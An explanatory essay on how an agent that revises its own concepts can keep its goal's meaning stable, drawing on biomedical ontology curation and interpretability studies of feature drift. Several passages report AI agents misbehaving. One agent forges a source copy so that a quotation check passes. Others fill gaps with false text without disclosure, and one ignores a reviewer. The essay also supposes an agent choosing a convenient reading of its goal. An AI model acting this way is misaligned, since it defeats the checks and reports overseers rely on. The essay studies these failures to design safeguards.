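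Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that different minds develop similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers have found similar internal representations in different neural networks. But many of these networks were trained on similar data, much of it produced by people, and that alone may explain the similarity.

The theorem assumes shared predictions from the start, so it doesn't conflict with this explanation. The concern is how far the agreement extends. According to the visual guide, a concept is natural only relative to a set of data, and if someone painted all the world's tulips blue, the old model of the field would have to change. Non-A, non-B hepatitis could have looked like one disease in an Italian transfusion ward until someone added patients from Delhi. Before relying on a concept in a goal, an agent should test it on data from places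 where the people who wrote the goal never worked.

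## What changes when the agent maintains its own concepts?

Few concepts in medical vocabularies meet the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, so curators usually work without its guarantee. They rely instead on other people, who can object to a change before it takes effect. An agent that revises its own world model has no such reviewers unless its designers provide them.

### Authority and notice

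One organization has the final say over each major ontology, as SNOMED International does over SNOMED CT. Users can request changes, often on a public web page where others can comment. When Gene Ontology's editors propose to retire a concept, they send a standard email with the reason, the number of experimental records that use the concept, and a link for comments.

Under OBO Foundry's Principle 13, developers should announce major changes, such as planned retirements and moves of large branches of the hierarchy, at least seven days before the release that contains them. A release note published with the change doesn't count, because it leaves no time to object. Mondo gives users more time by waiting two release cycles before a split.

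Principle 13 is only a recommendation, and developers can follow it without announcing new concepts. But in the invented hospital, adding the concept *Legionella* pneumonia changed the meaning of "other pneumonia".

Curators also have to decide when the science has changed enough to justify an edit. Under a tentative test in OBO Foundry's Principle 16, whose wording is still in progress, scientists have reached a consensus if several publications by independent laboratories reach the same conclusion over a year and less than 10% of published opinion in that time dissents. If experts still disagree, curators can leave the concept out or pick one view and note the controversy.

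The two main 1989 papers on hepatitis C would have failed this test on their own, because researchers at Chiron led both. Ontology editors could sensibly have waited for results from other laboratories, but blood banks had good reason to start testing donors as soon as they could. An agent can't pass the test by repeating its own analysis, because runs of the same model aren't independent in the way that separate laboratories are.

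### AI agents that help curators

Agents based on large language models already do some ontology maintenance. Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology uses one to research and draft concepts, and conventional software to check its edits. In an earlier test, a language model wrote plausible definitions with subtle errors that only the more expert curators noticed. AI4Curation's *AI Instructors Guide* describes agents that respond only to people on an authorized list and follow instructions in a plain-language file that users can propose changes to.

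SkillsMP, a website that collects instructions for agents, includes the Gene Ontology's instructions for retiring concepts under the title *term-obsoletion*. If a curator supplies an exact replacement that looks reasonable, the agent can proceed, but it must repair every reference to the old concept. In harder cases, it must consider the effects first. If the right course is unclear, it must change nothing and post its questions.

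The agent also has to look up the gene records that use the concept and read the papers they cite. For each record, it recommends a more specific concept, a broader one or removal, and quotes the passage that supports its choice. The instructions rule out complete merges, which Gene Ontology stopped making in 2022. If someone asks for a merge, the agent retires one concept and links it to the other, so the old entry is kept.

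An ambiguous concept can be hard to split because its successors may not cover everything it did. In one example from the instructions, the concept "leg development" covers any appendage an organism walks on. One suggested successor covers the limbs of tetrapods (four-limbed animals and their descendants) and the other covers the legs of insects, so a record about a spider's leg fits neither.

The table gives some early figures on how often curators accept agents' edits. They come from Mondo's *Dragon-AI-Agent PR Analysis* (2025) and a similar analysis by Uberon (2025), an ontology of animal anatomy. For comparison, the table also includes ordinary software, from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025).

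| Project | Agent's proposals accepted | Accepted without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mondo | 11 of 25 | 4 of 15 |
| Uberon | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Ordinary software | Sample of accepted proposals only | 261 of 475 |

Mondo's analysis gives the number of accepted proposals as 11 in one place and 15 in another. The agent's acceptance rate looks worse than it should, because seven of the 14 rejected proposals were for one disease. A reviewer kept asking the agent to correct its existing proposal, but the agent kept opening new ones instead. If those seven count as one, the agent succeeded in 11 of 19 cases rather than 11 of 25. The analysis also includes two attempts to retire "cone-rod dystrophy 12". The agent gave the wrong reason the first time, and the editors closed the second proposal without accepting it either.

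People make similar mistakes. In *AI semantics for biomedical data integration*, McLaughlin, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2026) asked an agent and three expert curators to import the same 104 concepts and add the same five diseases. The agent took 42 to 61 minutes and the curators took 78 to 175, but the curators' time included quality checks that the agent's work still needed. One of the requested diseases was "bronze diabetes", an outdated name for hemochromatosis, which the ontology already contained. Only one curator noticed, while the other two and the agent created a duplicate. The curators differed from one another about as much as they differed from the agent.

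In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026), five agents assigned concepts to descriptions of organisms' traits. On nearly every measure, the agents scored within the range of three trained curators, but the best curator outscored them on all four measures, by a clear margin on two. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2025) reports that a fact-checking agent had precision and recall above 0.9 on 689 statements.

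These results mostly concern adding concepts and tagging data. *Challenges with deploying agentic AI for biomedical data integration and curation*, a talk on experience with such agents, argues that the most valuable work is instead reorganizing ontologies, reconciling conflicting evidence and building consensus. Those tasks also matter most when a goal's concepts change.

### A procedure for an agent

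The following procedure is a reconstruction from the curators' practices. It isn't an existing system, although parts of it have precedents.

1. Log every change to a concept, with its type (such as a merge or split), its cause and the evidence for it.
2. Find every term in the goal that the change affects, including terms whose ancestors or siblings have changed.
3. If the old and new concepts mean exactly the same thing, update the goal automatically and keep a copy of the old wording.
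4. If a concept has several possible successors or none, leave that part of the goal alone and ask a person.
5. Decide a set of old cases again, and have a person review the decisions that change.

Until a person approves the result, the agent keeps acting on the previous version.

*Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) has a precedent for the log. It describes an agent that repairs its own ontology after each round of questions. Each proposed repair has the form

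σ = (*u*, *a*, δ, ρ),

where *u* is the item to change, *a* is "add", "delete" or "modify", δ is the new definition and ρ is the reason. A goal would also need one of Ceusters and Smith's four causes.

*A change language for ontologies and knowledge graphs* describes a way to keep such a log accurate. A curator writes a change in a standard format, and a program called Ontobot makes exactly that edit and submits it for review. If an agent could change its concepts only in this way, the log would include every edit it made.

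### One revision from start to finish

Suppose an agent runs a regional blood service in 1990. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Its goal is to prevent non-A, non-B hepatitis, and it must never use blood from anyone who has had either that disease or "type B hepatitis". Its world model then gains concepts for hepatitis C and hepatitis E. The agent also notices that it has separate entries for "type B hepatitis" and "hepatitis B".

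The agent logs the duplicate as a merge and gives an encoding mistake as the reason. It logs the change to non-A, non-B hepatitis as a split and gives new science as the reason, with a third group for patients whose illness is still unexplained. It then searches the goal and finds that the merge affects the rule about donors and the split affects both parts of the goal.

The agent automatically replaces "type B hepatitis" with "hepatitis B". The concept that was split has no exact match, so the agent asks the managers whether its goal includes preventing hepatitis E. Until they answer, it continues to screen blood and spends nothing on clean water.

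The managers answer that they want to prevent any hepatitis people catch from the service's blood, which wasn't one of the successors. The goal now covers the few cases of hepatitis E that people catch from transfusions, and excludes hepatitis C that people catch from shared needles. If the agent had made the managers choose from a list of viruses, it would have got the goal wrong.

Finally, the agent decides 1,000 old donor cases again. This test needs a control, as *AgentOnto* (2026) shows with a data-analysis agent that updates its ontology when users correct it. The researchers repeated 29 requests that the agent had answered correctly before the updates. With the updated ontology, it got all 29 right again. But when they left the ontology unchanged, it got seven wrong, because the language model didn't reproduce its earlier analysis.

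The blood service's agent therefore first runs the old version again, and 12 decisions change even though the version is the same. It then runs the new version, and 52 decisions change. The managers find that 40 of these involve donors with an old diagnosis of non-A, non-B hepatitis and a negative test for hepatitis C. The agent had concluded that the old diagnosis was wrong and removed it from these donors' files, so the agent now accepts their blood.

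That is dangerous, because the first test missed many infections and some of these donors may have had another virus. The managers restore the old diagnoses and keep the donors off the list. The first four steps couldn't have caught this mistake, because the agent had changed the records, not the wording of the rule.

### A convenient reading of the goal

An agent that translates its own goal into new concepts might gain from picking one meaning over another, because it is also trying to achieve that goal. An editor at SNOMED International has no such stake in what "end-stage renal disease" means.

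Suppose the goal has two equally likely readings. Action A scores 90 points on the first and 0 on the second, while action B scores 60 on both. An agent that takes its uncertainty seriously compares the averages,

A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45, and B: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 60,

and chooses B. An agent that can pick its own reading chooses the first reading and action A, for 90 points. With the hepatitis goal, it could do even better by counting only patients who still get the old label.

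*Agentic Biomedical Curation*, a draft paper about a database of disease mechanisms, describes a real agent that exploited the checks on its work. The agent had to support a claim with a quotation, and a program rejected the quotation because it wasn't in the stored copy of the source. When the agent was told to fix the error, it created a false copy of the source that contained the quotation, and every automatic check then passed.

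The best reply is to have a person or a separate program, rather than the agent, estimate how likely each reading of the goal is. They would use evidence about the goal's authors, without seeing how well the agent could score on each reading. Ontology curators already benefit from a similar separation. American hospitals could earn more by recording sepsis more often, but they couldn't change SNOMED CT's definition of sepsis.

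Separation works only if the agent can't edit what the checks depend on. The database's developers responded by forbidding agents to edit stored sources by hand and adding a check for suspicious files. They admit that a well-made forgery could still pass, and plan to download the sources again and compare them. In the blood service, the agent likewise shouldn't be able to change the log, the original records or the test cases, or choose which cases the managers see.

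An agent can write a false record even when it isn't trying to score well. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 37 participants practiced curating the Gene Ontology with agents. The tool for retrieving paper abstracts sometimes failed, and a substitute returned incomplete text. Agents then filled the gaps with plausible but false text and didn't tell anyone. An agent that revises its own concepts could make the same mistake, so removing the incentive to score well isn't enough to prevent false records.

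### Concepts inside a neural network

The procedure assumes that the agent has a list of concepts. A neural network, the type of program behind language models, has only long lists of numbers that change as it processes text. Researchers try to extract concepts from these numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers by combining a few fixed patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature is active only for one recognizable thing, such as prepositions.

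Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied two small language models at seven points in their training. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at each point, and matched features that were active on much the same text. Features appeared, disappeared and became broader or narrower about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterward. In the smaller model, 43% of the quarter of features with the most widely spread activity at that point lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the narrowest activity.

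About 50 features in each model lasted through most of the training. What they responded to was largely settled after the first 1%, but the patterns the model used for them kept changing. Putting the early patterns back into the finished smaller model raised its prediction error by 0.96 nats from its normal level of about 2.9 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing the features altogether raised it slightly less, by 0.90 nats.

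This is the opposite of what happened with the sepsis codes, where the identifier stayed the same and its use changed. If a programmer had attached a goal to one of these features by its pattern, the goal could have stopped referring to the concept even though the concept still existed. It would be safer to identify the concept by what it responds to.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how three models with about a billion parameters each learned to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the dogs bark". They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for several versions of a model. They estimated how much switching off each feature would affect the model's preference for the right verb. The table shows how four features' effects in one model were divided among three stages of its training, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion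 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| "Man", as a word or part of one | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The model seems to have moved from endings toward more general categories. The effect of "man" on verbs almost disappeared and then returned, a little like the SNOMED CT entry for saquinavir that editors retired and reinstated. But the table measures only effects on verbs, so the model may have used the concept elsewhere the whole time.

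Both studies cover pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. An agent already in use is more likely to go through fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning or the deliberate removal of knowledge, and reports signs that some original features are gradually suppressed or removed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a method that found features responsible for the new behavior in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested. The method reported no differences when nothing had changed.

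Earlier methods were less reliable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chatbot. The standard crosscoder labeled many concepts as new even though the original model already had them.

Splits are especially hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) notes that a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, so an apparent split may come from the researcher's choice of dictionary size. A narrow feature can also take over part of a broad one, which *Tree SAE* (2026) calls absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The broad feature then covers only the remaining cases, as the category "other pneumonia" does, but nothing marks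 it as residual.

A sparse autoencoder may even miss the real concepts. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 autoencoders trained on artificial data made from 256 known features. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly but found only 215 of a possible 51,200 matches to the true features, or 0.42%. Splitting appeared in five of 20 runs with a dictionary of 512 items, and the merging that theory predicted never appeared. Real networks may be easier to read, but accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are right.

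An agent could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the concepts in its goal in a written ontology outside the network. Both *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* and *AgentOnto* describe agents with such an ontology. People can read its definitions and log changes to them. But the network still classifies patients under each definition, and further training can change which patients it includes without changing the text. This is the same kind of drift as doctors applying the sepsis codes to milder cases, and it needs the same check against fixed cases.

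### Change without releases

Ontologies come out in numbered releases, often a month or more apart. A learning agent could revise its concepts every second, so giving seven days' notice of each revision would be unworkable.

The agent can still create releases for itself. It would learn continuously in one copy of its world model but evaluate its goal with the last version a person approved. This limits how often anyone has to review changes, but it means the agent acts on older concepts. Even a week's delay could be harmful in a new epidemic, so the agent would also need a way to request an urgent review.

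Small changes can add up between reviews. If each update reclassifies a random 1% of cases, the share that has changed at least once after 50 updates is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

An alarm set to go off when an update differs from the previous one by 5% would never sound. The agent should therefore also compare each candidate with the first version approved by the people who wrote the goal.

Stecher and colleagues' results suggest that such changes slow greatly as training continues. This slowdown may not help an agent that moves to a new hospital, because new data could start another period of rapid change. Performance tests may also miss internal changes. In one model Bayazit and colleagues studied, accuracy mostly leveled off after 33 billion tokens, but internal activity kept changing until 3 trillion.

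### Asking what a concept was for

A curator who doesn't understand an old concept can often ask the person who requested it. An agent can too, and Gene Ontology instructs agents to ask when they are unsure. The blood service's agent needed only one answer to fix its goal.

The agent's designers can prepare for a time when nobody is available to answer its questions. They could store each goal term with its purpose and some examples of what it should and shouldn't cover. For a blood bank in 1990, the purpose "We don't want our blood to make people ill" would have been more useful than any definition of non-A, non-B hepatitis. Institutions often lose this information, as SNOMED CT's retired concepts of unknown meaning suggest.

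Asking people also has limits. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* warns that when agents produce more than people can check, reviewers start approving work without checking it properly. An agent whose goal has a dozen terms should have few enough questions to avoid this if it asks only about changes that affect its decisions. The agent must also follow the answers, which Mondo's agent repeatedly failed to do.

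The people who wrote a goal sometimes have no existing view on how it applies to a new concept. For example, people who wrote one in 1985 had no opinion about hepatitis E as a separate disease, so when an agent asks them about it later, they have to make a new decision, and they may disagree with one another. *Mondo*, a paper about the Mondo project, describes a platform the project is introducing where experts can work toward agreement on the names, definitions and classifications of its own concepts.

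An agent would also have to know whose decision counts. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on data systems for AI, lists as an open question how experts, engineers and agents should share responsibility for an ontology's correctness. In the blood service, a doctor might want to prevent all viral hepatitis, while the manager who pays for the tests cares only about hepatitis spread by transfusion. The agent can't settle that disagreement by studying viruses.
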